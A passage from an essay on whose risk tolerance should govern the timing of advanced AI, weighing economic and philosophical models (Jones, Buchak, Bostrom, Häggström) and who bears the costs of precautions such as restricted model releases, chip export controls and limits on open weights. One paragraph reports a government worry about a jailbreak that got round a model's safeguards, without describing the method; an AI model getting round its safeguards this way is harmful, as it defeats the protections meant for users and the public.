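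The surveys used different questions, so the change may be smaller than it looks. They also don't show why researchers want to slow down. A researcher who puts the risk at 20% may want a pause even though they would accept much more risk than the average voter. If safety work later brought that estimate down to 3%, the researcher might be ready to go ahead while the voter still found the risk far too high.

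Jones told SIEPR that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person, and so be more willing to gamble. This is a conjecture, but a plausible one, because founding a company is risky and successful founders stand to gain far more than most people. It is a reason not to assume that a panel of technically qualified people would set the same limit on risk as the public would.

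### Whose attitude to risk should count?

Everyone's survival depends on the same decision, so somebody's tolerance for risk has to prevail. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (*Ethics*, 2017), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that when we choose for another person, we should use their attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

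Suppose a doctor has to treat an unconscious patient with a crushed leg. One operation will certainly save the patient's life but leave a limp. Another would probably restore the leg fully, but has a small chance of killing the patient. Many patients would choose the second operation, and the doctor might choose it for herself. Under Buchak's principle, she should still perform the first. It seems worse to impose a gamble on a patient who could reasonably have refused it than to withhold one they would have wanted.

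By "attitude to risk" Buchak means something different from Jones's coefficient, which measures only how fast consumption loses its value. She thinks that two people can agree exactly on how good each outcome would be, and one of them can still reasonably give more weight to the worse outcomes. For a gamble with two outcomes, her theory gives:

value = worse outcome + *r*(*p*) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

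Here *p* is the probability of the better outcome, and *r* is a function that describes the person's attitude to risk. In the standard theory, *r*(*p*) is *p*. For a cautious person, *r*(*p*) might be *p*<sup>2</sup>, so a 90% chance of the better outcome gets a weight of only 0.81.

In Jones's first model, where extinction has a value of zero, this cautious attitude squares the probability of survival, which has the same effect as doubling the annual risk. The average American, who would have used the AI for 4.5 years at a 1% annual risk, now refuses. The person with half as much consumption now narrowly refuses at 2%, but at 1% would still use the AI for 5.4 years, with a total risk of about 5%. If a government applied the same cautious attitude to everyone, both people would be more careful, but they would still disagree at half the annual risk at which they disagreed before.

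One objection to the principle is that it gives the most cautious people something close to a veto. The doctor has one patient, but a decision about frontier AI affects billions of people, and we know that many of them would take a risk that others would refuse. Buchak's exception for known attitudes doesn't settle whose attitude to use when they conflict. If we always follow the most cautious, people who wanted to take the risk lose the gains they expected, and they may be the people who have the least.

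Forgoing advanced AI may also be riskier than it looks. The doctor's first operation is certain to save the patient, but a world without advanced AI still has pandemics, wars and incurable diseases. A very cautious person who gave extra weight to those outcomes might therefore want the AI.

Buchak limits the principle to reasonable attitudes to risk, which prevents a person who would accept no risk from blocking everything. But then someone has to decide which attitudes are reasonable. Knowing how AI models work doesn't qualify anyone to do that, and a government that sets an official threshold does it at least implicitly.

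### Risks that nearly everyone might refuse

These differences in tolerance may matter less if the danger is as large as some experts think. Axios notes that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. The comparison isn't quite fair, since AI might offer much more than a flight does, and a nervous passenger can stay at home. But Jones's second model, which counts the benefits, often leads to the same conclusion. With a risk aversion of 2 or 3 and no improvement in mortality, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of at most 7.1%. Hubinger estimates the risk at over 10%, and Hinton puts it as high as 20%.

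Another economic model, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), supports even more caution. In that model, a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would give up almost all consumption to avoid an extinction risk that starts near zero but keeps rising. The planner would still give up a substantial share if the risk levelled off at a level that seemed almost negligible, particularly if AI brought fast growth and the planner was patient.

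The agreement would be weaker if AI also halved mortality, because Jones's cutoffs for acceptable risk would then rise to at least 26.5%, above the estimates of Hubinger, Hinton and Amodei. If we apply Buchak's cautious attitude to the chance of extinction, the cutoffs fall to about 14% to 16%, which would rule out a 20% risk but not a 10% one. Timing also matters, because a 10% risk that builds up steadily over ten years is only about 1% a year. In that case, an average American with a risk aversion of 2 would use the AI for 4.5 years before stopping.

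But these cutoffs apply to a choice between AI now and no AI ever. Jones accepts that it may be best to wait while safety work is reducing the risk. A person who would take a 25% risk rather than never have the new medicines could sensibly prefer to get them ten years later at a 2% risk. Four-fifths of the Australians in SARA preferred this kind of delay.

The agreement also includes only people who believe the high estimates, so LeCun has no reason to join it. Among those who do, a person who would accept a risk of up to 5% and a person who would accept up to 0.5% can both vote against releasing a system with a 10% risk. If its developers reduced the risk to 2%, the first would vote to release it and the second would not, even if both trusted the new figure.

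## Who gains and who loses from delay

Four-fifths of the Australians in the SARA survey would wait ten years for a much safer AI. A healthy 25-year-old who says this gives up very little, but a person with incurable cancer would probably die during the wait. When a beneficial technology arrives later, people can lose lives, health or income, and these losses can be very unequal even when everyone gets the same reduction in risk.

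The largest of these losses may be medical. Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that about 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year. If advanced AI could prevent most of those deaths, a year's delay would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths. But with about 8 billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation. The value of a delay to people alive today therefore depends on how much safer it makes them.

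Bostrom's earlier work supplied the public-good claim in premise 2. In the new paper, he asks when people now alive should want superintelligence to arrive, and finds that different people should want different dates. He adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only benefits and harms to people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. In practice, he counts only people alive today. He doesn't say this is the right view overall, and he leaves future generations for later work.

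### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, while some critics compare it to Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease has a small chance of dying on any given day, which adds up over the months. An operation carries a much larger risk all at once, but if it succeeds, the patient gets many more years in better health. A sensible patient might have the operation soon, or wait if surgeons are getting better quickly.

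His first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

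This is true for any *x* below about 97%.

The figure is less robust than it looks. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. It also falls if people care less about the distant future. Bostrom's later models discount each year of life by 3% for every year that it lies ahead, and his formulas then give these limits:

| Life expectancy after a safe launch | No discounting | 3% discounting |
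|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 44% |
| 60 years | 33% | 15% |

All four limits are still far above the 1% risk that half of the Australians refused.

### Waiting while safety improves

The choice between now and never leaves out the most obvious alternative, which is to launch later. In Bostrom's second model, safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year. At 10% a year, a risk of 20% falls to 18% after one year and 16.2% after two. Meanwhile, people keep dying of other causes at a rate of 2.5% a year, which is what a life expectancy of 40 years implies if the rate never changes. These are the waits that maximise life expectancy, without discounting:

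| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If the initial risk is 50% or 80%, the best wait is longest when safety progress is fairly slow. If progress is very fast, AI is soon safe enough that no further delay is needed. If progress is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths that occur in the meantime.

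The 2.5% death rate in Bostrom's formula is too high for the next few years. It gives the right average lifespan, but people die at low rates when young and high rates when old, and 62 million deaths among 8 billion people is only about 0.8% a year. With a rate of 0.8%, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from eight months to about eleven years. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, since today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, but the model clearly exaggerates the harm of a short delay.

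Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves steadily. He thinks researchers will learn fastest once they have the finished system to study, and that their progress will slow after they have solved the easier problems. In one scenario, the system already exists, and the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. If the initial risk is 20% or 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, until the end of the period when risk falls at 25% a year. If the initial risk is 5%, the best pause is less than four months.

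He therefore advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that they should reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause before full deployment. In some scenarios he would even speed up the earlier work, to reach the period of fast safety progress sooner. But the launch would still be risky after a short pause, since in the scenario above 1.3 years of work only cuts the risk from 20% to about 10%.

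The best pause also depends on what people learn during it. In another version of the model, nobody knows the initial risk, and researchers run a new safety test each time their work has cut the danger by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time. The best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to wait longer if it keeps failing. This is a natural job for experts, but the tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, and many people would accept only the lower one.

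### Why the old, the sick and the poor should prefer earlier dates

These results are all for an average person, but Bostrom accepts that the best launch date, judged by self-interest, varies from person to person. The old and the sick have less time to wait. People whose lives are going badly have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds.

A simple example shows how large the differences can be. Suppose a person cares only about living to see a safe launch. Let *p* be the present risk from AI, *m* the person's chance of dying of something else within a year, and *d* the amount by which a year's wait would lower *p*. Launching now gives the person a 1 − *p* chance of success. After a year's wait, the chance is (1 − *m*)(1 − *p* + *d*), because the person must survive both the year and the launch. Waiting is better if:

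*d* > *m*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *m*)

If the present risk of AI catastrophe is 10%, an 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying within the year gains from waiting until next year only if the risk falls by more than 4.7 percentage points. A 30-year-old with a 0.1% chance of dying gains if the risk falls by more than about 0.09 points.

Now suppose that the risk from AI falls by a tenth each year, so the first year's wait lowers it by one point. Suppose also that death rates rise smoothly with age between the two figures just given, which puts a 55-year-old's at 0.7%. Each person's chance of living to see a safe launch is:

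| Age today | Fall needed for a year's wait to help | Launch now | Launch in 3 years | Launch in 13 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.09 points | 90% | 92% | 95% |
| 55 | 0.64 points | 90% | 91% | 84% |
| 80 | 4.7 points | 90% | 78% | 31% |

The 30-year-old does best with a wait of 13 years, the 55-year-old with 3 and the 80-year-old with none. At this rate of progress, the 80-year-old should prefer an immediate launch if the risk of catastrophe is below about 34%. The three can agree on every fact in the table and still want different launch dates, so premise 2 fails here even though a lower risk benefits all of them.

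For seriously ill people, *m* may be larger than *p*, and then no reduction in risk is large enough to make waiting worthwhile for them. If *p* is below 50%, a person with a 50% chance of dying this year would lose from a year's delay even if it made AI perfectly safe.

Poverty affects the calculation differently, by lowering quality of life. Suppose AI would add 20 years to a remaining life of 40 and raise everyone's quality of life to 10 on a ten-point scale. Launching now would then be better than never launching at risks of up to 47% for a comfortable person now at 8, and up to 73% for a poor person now at 4. Jones's model gave a similar result for income. People in poor countries also have less time to wait. Bostrom notes that they have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

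### Giving priority to the worse off

Many people think a government should give extra weight to those who are worst off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. If the worst off are mostly old, sick or poor, this extra weight makes the best date for advanced AI earlier.

A group has five people aged 30, three aged 55 and one aged 80, with the same risks as before. If each person counts equally, waiting two years is narrowly the best policy. On average, 8.13 of the nine will live to see a safe launch, compared with 8.10 if it happens now. If the 80-year-old counts double, an immediate launch is best, and the only reason for the change is a moral judgement about whose survival should count for more.

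But are the old really worse off? They have fewer years ahead of them, but they have already had more. Bostrom considers four ways to measure this:

- **Years remaining:** the old are worse off, so the launch should come sooner.
- **Years already lived:** the young are worse off, which favours a later launch.
- **Total length of life:** in rich countries, people around 80 may have the shortest total lives, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress and the very old have already outlived most others. This again favours an earlier launch, but in poor countries high infant mortality makes the answer unclear.
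- **A "full cup":** life beyond about 70 adds little, so the old have little to gain and the young have a lot to lose. This favours a much later launch.

Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim just because he has lived less so far. Bostrom also disputes the fourth measure, arguing that old age seems less valuable only because it now brings illness and loneliness, which AI might cure. Even without such cures, more than two-thirds of the hospital patients over 80 in a 1998 study would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

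These arguments are reasonable, but the "full cup" may deserve more weight than he gives it. A person of 85 can value her life highly and still think that a child's claim to reach 70 is stronger than her own claim to reach 1,000. Doctors and AI researchers have no special knowledge that would settle whose claim is stronger.

### Objections to the model

Bostrom also published *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a discussion forum, where several readers found the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary. He agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high, but said that his fuller models depend on it much less. That seems right, because with 3% discounting, even a lifespan of a billion years would raise the acceptable risk only from 44% to 45%. The assumption that AI will stop ageing at all is more important.

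Another reader objected that the paper covers only one route to longer lives. If ordinary medicine, perhaps with the help of weaker AI, could slow ageing within a few decades, people could have most of the benefit without the risk. Bostrom does model this, and says that if we became confident that medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch, because most people alive now would still be alive then. But he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. In his reply he says that progress on ageing has been slow, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

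Such medicine would also bring the interests of the old and the young closer together. If it cut the 80-year-old's yearly chance of death from 5% to 0.5%, she would gain from a year's delay that lowered the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.45 percentage points, and the delay in the example lowers it by a full point.

People also care about their families. In the example, waiting a year lowers the 80-year-old's chance of seeing a safe launch by about 3.6 percentage points and raises a 30-year-old's by 0.9. If she has four 30-year-old grandchildren and values their survival as much as her own, she should prefer to wait. Bostrom replies that grandchildren love their grandparents too, so these concerns may roughly cancel out. Even if they cancel out overall, they may still reduce conflict, because a family whose members all care equally about one another will agree on a date. But that date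 depends on how many of them are young, and some old people have no grandchildren.

The poor should want an early launch only if they expect to share in the results. One forum reader imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would then rise from 40 years to about 40.0005 if the launch carried no risk, so the launch would raise it only if the risk were below about one in 80,000. Everyone except the billionaires would bear the risk and get nothing. Bostrom says that who gets the benefits is outside the scope of his paper, but his argument about priority for the worst off depends on it. Under his model, even a small chance of access could justify a large risk. A person with a 1% chance of getting the treatment could raise her life expectancy by accepting a risk of up to 25%, because 1,400 years is so long. Few people would take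 that gamble, which suggests that life expectancy is a poor measure of what they want.

### Häggström's objection about consent

In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes the most hostile case against Bostrom's paper. He objects that Bostrom counts only living people, and mostly counts their well-being while ignoring their other preferences. Häggström cares about future generations, but the calculation leaves out this preference even though he is alive. He thinks most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. It would be paternalistic for an analyst to reply that they have misunderstood their own interests, and Häggström won't accept paternalism that carries a 95% risk of killing everyone.

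Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient decides for herself whether to have the operation, but with superintelligence everyone undergoes the same operation at once. Häggström accepts that requiring every person's agreement would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of "a solid majority" of the world's population.

In the forum discussion, Bostrom says he isn't arguing for the person-affecting view and that it may be one part of a more complicated morality. He also says one can work out how a choice affects different people without deciding who should make it. This is a fair defence of the calculations. In the paper, he says the calculations don't support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving research into secret programmes or creating a control apparatus that becomes totalitarian.

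Häggström calls the passage that adopts the person-affecting view a "deniability clause", because it would let Bostrom disown the paper's conclusions as merely the results of a calculation. He has a point, since Bostrom compares the decision to surgery without that qualification, which makes it look like a medical decision. But Häggström's own proposal also has losers. If a majority of the world refused consent, the dying would lose what might be their only chance, and holding a vote wouldn't reduce that loss.

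### Do older people want faster AI?

Older Americans are more likely than younger ones to think AI development is moving too fast, though they would be the most impatient for AI if they followed Bostrom's reasoning. According to YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026), 79% of people aged 65 and over think it is moving too fast, compared with 64% of adults under 30. Only 2% of all respondents said it was moving too slowly.

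Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, also found that 63% of American adults think AI is advancing too quickly, while just 2% think it is advancing too slowly. Older people seem keener to slow AI down, even though they are less likely to predict harm from it. Adults under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years, at 48%, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

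Bostrom expects some of this, noting in a footnote that people's stated wishes may differ from their interests because they have different beliefs about the risks and benefits, care about their families or future generations, or misjudge what is good for them. The questions also have little to do with his model. A retired teacher who says that AI is moving too fast may be thinking about chatbots and fraud, and nobody has told her that AI might cure her arthritis. A survey could test the model by offering people of different ages the same cure with the same risk and asking how long they would wait.

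These polls could lend some support to premise 2. If old and young both want AI to slow down, delay may create fewer political opponents than Bostrom's models imply. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, also reports that eight in ten American voters prefer careful development to rapid progress. But even a few per cent of a large country is millions of people, and some of them may be ill enough to have a very strong reason to object. The polls also cover only Americans and don't measure how long a delay people would support.

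### People who do not exist yet

The discussion so far leaves out future generations, who have the most to lose from extinction. Bostrom once focused on them, arguing in 2003 that if we care about total well-being, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, and if civilisation could flourish for one billion, a one-point increase in the chance of that future is worth 10 million years of it. By comparison, a delay of ten or even a thousand years is a tiny loss.

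Bostrom has not necessarily changed his mind. In the same 2003 paper, he added that someone who takes a person-affecting view would have to balance safety against speed, since people alive now benefit only if the technology arrives before they die. The 2026 paper works out that case in detail.

The two views lead to very different dates. In the example with a 10% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the 80-year-old wants no delay and the 30-year-old wants 13 years. By the 2003 exchange rate, a year's wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least a ten-millionth of a percentage point. The wait should then last about 150 years, until the risk is around one in 100 million and everyone alive today is dead.

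That answer assumes that nothing else could destroy humanity in the meantime. If other causes have a 0.1% chance of driving humanity extinct each year, and a safe superintelligence would prevent this, then humanity as a whole is in the position of a patient with *m* = 0.1%. The formula from the earlier example then gives a wait of about 22 years instead of 150. Experts on nuclear war or pandemics could help estimate that 0.1%, so a large part of this disagreement is about facts.

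Someone can want a much longer delay without fully accepting the 2003 view. One forum reader recalculated Bostrom's waiting model for people who would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait rises from eight months to 11 years. These people could still expect to live for about 1,000 years, so the sacrifice would hardly be painful if the model is right about what AI can do.

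Another objection is that Bostrom's simple model leaves out part of what makes extinction bad. In the model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, if the survivors get their 1,400 years. But in the second case, the survivors can have children and humanity continues. Anyone who thinks this matters even slightly should consider the first case worse.

Most voters seem to give future people some weight, but much less than they give people alive today. On the forum, critics told Bostrom that governments already plan for the distant future, for example when they decide how to store nuclear waste for centuries. He replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens and often leave debts to later ones. Both observations are true. Giving future people some weight lengthens the delay, but we can't tell from these observations by how much.

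In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that delay has downsides for people alive today, but thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably restrain AI development quite a lot. He works at Anthropic, but the views are his own. He puts particular weight on having the option to slow down if the evidence of danger gets stronger. This option is easier to support than a fixed delay, because a dying patient loses much less from it than from an actual slowdown. Carlsmith also worries that international restraint could concentrate power, which could harm future people too.

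### Should someone act for future people?

Future people can't vote, pay for their own protection or complain about our mistakes. This justifies delegation for a different reason from the one in premise 3. Courts appoint guardians for young children because children can't defend their own interests. A legislature could likewise appoint trustees for future generations, with power to hold back a dangerous system. Elected politicians might be too impatient to hold one back themselves, since only people alive now can vote them out.

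The argument for trustees is serious, but it starts from the fact that some people lose from delay. Trustees would be needed because the interests of future people conflict with those of some people alive today, and future people can't vote. If the trustees imposed the 13-year wait in the example, they would cut the 80-year-old's chance of seeing a safe launch from 90% to 31%. She could reasonably ask who gave them the right to do that, and they would have to concede that she had lost something.

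A guardian's duties are also much clearer than those of a trustee for future people. A court can check whether a child is fed, healthy and at school, and the child can object after growing up. Trustees for the future would have to know how much weight to give people who may never exist. Equal weight could mean waiting 150 years, while a small weight might mean waiting 11. If legislators don't specify the weight, the trustees will choose it themselves, and future people won't be able to object to their choice.

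The trustees would also have interests of their own. Bostrom warns that if the people who control the launch are always neither very old nor very sick, they may always prefer to wait. By the time their chosen date arrives, an equally healthy group may have replaced them and want its own delay. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, and worries more about a single dominant actor or an international body with wide discretion over timing. Endless delay could also harm future people if it left them exposed to dangers that a safe superintelligence would have removed.

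Legislators could give the trustees a narrower role, with the right to see the safety evidence, argue publicly for future people and force a second vote before a launch. The living would still make the final decision, but they would have to hear the case for waiting from someone whose job is to make it. A patients' organisation could ask for the same rights, since people who are dying now are too few to win a vote.

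## Who pays for precaution

People who die waiting for a cure lose the most from delay. Most precautions also make somebody lose money, sales or a helpful tool, and the size of that loss depends a great deal on how a government designs the rule.

Suppose a council wants fewer deaths on a fast road. A lower speed limit makes every journey longer, however the rule is written. If the council has no speed cameras and closes the road at night instead, nurses on the night shift must take a long detour. A better design, using cameras, would avoid the detour but not the longer journeys. If every burden of AI safety were like the detour, a well-designed precaution would leave no losers and premise 2 would hold. If some are like the longer journeys, somebody has to lose, at least before any compensation.

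### Testing and limited release

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software. Some of these flaws had gone undetected for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic didn't release the model to the public. It gave access to about a dozen large organisations, nearly all of them American, through a programme called Project Glasswing. They included Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. About forty other organisations that maintain important software also got access.

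The European Commission had to wait longer. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that on 1 June, nearly eight weeks after the announcement, the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos. The European Union had bargaining power because it has about 450 million inhabitants and can fine AI companies. A small country that is neither an important market nor an important regulator for Anthropic has much less.

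Any such list has to exclude attackers, but whoever draws it up can choose who else to include. If an American company starts with other American companies, the systems that Americans use most will be repaired first.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that lets US officials help draw up such lists. According to a law firm's summary, Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials use classified tests of a model's cyberattack skills to decide whether the order covers it. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out compulsory licensing.

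The 30 days were a compromise. According to Wang's (2026) article in a Chinese defence newspaper, *美发布新版人工智能行政令* ("US issues new AI executive order"), an early draft allowed 90 days and some people in the industry pressed for 14.

Developers lose a month of sales while they wait, but if they all wait, none falls behind its competitors. Most of the burden therefore falls on their customers, who get every new model a month later. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by Hayes, Jolson and fellow lawyers at Fenwick, warns of this delay for businesses that rely on frontier models but don't build them. A month's delay is a small burden if officials find serious faults in that time, and it is hard to see how anyone could test a model before release without some delay.

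The burdens on foreigners are less obvious. Wang argues that the "trusted partner" rule exports American safety standards and creates a "small circle" that outsiders will struggle to enter. He also points out that the order gives the US National Security Agency regular early access to frontier models. A foreign government might reasonably dislike this, since the agency spies on foreign governments and could use what it learns about their software.

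Secrecy about the rules adds a burden that testing doesn't require. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) explains that by October the administration had still not published the framework, and that outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing those models with other governments. The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about the framework, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). Officials have a good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, because attackers could learn from them, but there seems to be much less reason to keep a developer's customers from knowing which models the government will review. Even before this, the administration's shifting plans had made some people in the industry wish for a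 return to Biden-style regulation, according to *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026).

### The withdrawal of two models

The most expensive precaution of the summer came on the evening of 12 June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 to the public three days earlier, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026).

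The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, but not Americans. The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* stresses that the directive did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic switched both models off for everybody because it couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*). Users got the models back on 1 July.

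The government was apparently worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique had uncovered only a few minor, known flaws, and that other companies' public models could find them too. If that is right, the shutdown made the world very little safer. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government's letter gave no details, so outsiders can't easily check its claims.

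Much of the harm came from sorting people by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to follow the order exactly, a Brazilian doctor would have lost access while an American criminal kept it. An order to switch off the models' cybersecurity functions would not have affected the doctor. It would still have hurt people who use those functions to defend computer systems, but they are far fewer than the "hundreds of millions" who, by Anthropic's account, had access to the model.

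Graylin and Rosenwasser add that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading American AI companies are foreign-born. Some have presumably become US citizens, but a ban on foreign nationals would still lock many engineers out of the models they build, including some who work on the safeguards that worried the government.

OpenAI also had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split the model into restricted tiers because government officials decided it had similar capabilities, Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

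### Chips and the countries in the middle

The United States had used export controls on AI chips for years before it used them on a model. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that divided the whole world into three groups:

| Group | Members | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| **Close allies** | 18 countries and territories, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unlimited |
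| **Middle group** | Most of the world, including India, Brazil, Poland, Switzerland and Singapore | About 50,000 chips per country up to 2027, with some exceptions |
| **Arms-embargoed countries** | China, Russia and about twenty others | Almost none |

The main aims were to keep the most powerful AI in friendly countries and to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through third countries. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips didn't count towards the cap. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington, and approved companies could buy more.

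The middle group therefore bore much of the burden of keeping chips from China, although most of its members had done nothing wrong. The European Commission said it was concerned because 17 of the EU's 27 members were in that group, while the other ten were classed as close allies. It argued that selling chips to Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States and did not threaten its security. Poland's government also objected.

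The basic cap was also the same for every country in the middle group, whatever its population. It allowed India about 35 chips per million people and Portugal about 4,700. Preventing smuggling doesn't require that difference. Washington can track the chips by making buyers report where they are and submit to inspections. Buyers would spend some money and give up some privacy, but this wouldn't limit how much computing a law-abiding country can do.

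The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Commerce Department said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". So the middle group never bore most of the expected costs, though some investors may have changed their plans before the withdrawal. The episode shows that allies who agree about a danger can quarrel bitterly over who should bear the inconvenience of the response.

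Controls on sales to China stayed in place, and people disagree about whether they work. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that Chinese companies narrowed the gap with American ones during three years of tightening restrictions, and argue that the controls pushed China to build a cheaper and more self-sufficient industry. Anthropic, in an essay on how the competition might look in 2028, credits the controls with preserving a substantial American lead in computing power. Both could be right, since Chinese companies might have caught up even faster with better chips. But if the controls do little to hold back dangerous AI, they impose costs on Chinese buyers and American chipmakers while adding very little safety.

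### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without paying the developer or asking permission.

Developers lose control of a model once they publish it, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A company that offers its model only over the internet can block a terrorist's account and leave a clinic's account open. Developers can't do that with a model that both have already downloaded. A limit on dangerous downloadable models therefore has to apply before publication, so the clinic loses the model too. As with the longer journeys on the road, good drafting can't remove this loss completely.

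The burden of a ban on downloadable models would fall on people who can't afford the alternatives or don't trust them. Suppose an education charity runs a tutoring service on a downloaded model for $2,000 a month, and a comparable American model would cost $10,000. A ban would force the charity to find another $8,000 a month or teach a fifth as many children.

Another advantage of a downloaded copy is that Washington can't switch it off, as the events of June made plain. The day after the order to Anthropic, the Chinese company Z.ai released a downloadable model and advertised that any business could run it on its own machines. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, based on one from the Chinese company Alibaba. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that the timing was no coincidence. The models must already have been nearly ready, so the order can't have caused anyone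 to build them, but it gave their makers a strong selling point.

Many users had already switched to downloadable Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a platform that passes users' requests to different companies' models, they went from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. The platform probably attracts people who compare prices, so the figure may overstate their market share. But governments use these models too. Singapore's national model and K2-Think, from the United Arab Emirates, are both built on Alibaba's models.

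A limit would burden these users much less if it applied only to models above a certain level of danger and exempted older ones. If the best downloadable models are some months behind the frontier, a government could ask developers to wait a few more months before publishing a dangerous one, while banks and hospitals repair their systems. The charity would then get a better tutor in the autumn instead of the spring.

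The United States probably could not impose such a limit alone. Its Supreme Court has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating downloadable models, as Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*. Even if the government stopped American companies from publishing weights, users could turn to Chinese models with the same capabilities, so American developers would lose users and the danger would hardly change.

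### Slowing the whole industry

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that asks the US government to support an international effort to make a slowdown possible. They worried that AI would soon automate AI research, and that progress would then outrun people's ability to control the results. They wanted the option of slowing down, but didn't ask anyone to do so yet. Nolan quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause".

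Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters that he had talked with the White House about the need to pace AI, "which I think is in everyone's interest". This is very close to premise 1, and it leaves the same question open, because a slowdown could be better for everyone than a catastrophe and still burden some people much more than others.

Shareholders are the most obvious example of people who would pay for precaution. According to Axios, about 40% of the American stock market depends on people's hopes for AI, and a third of American wealth is in those shares. If a slowdown cut their price by a tenth, American wealth would fall by about 3%. People with ordinary pensions would lose money, as would billionaires.

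But investors might lose even more without a slowdown. Graylin and Rosenwasser expect the largest technology companies to spend about $725 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027, and they fear that revenues will never justify the spending. If they are right, a slowdown would keep investors from putting some of that money into projects that lose it.

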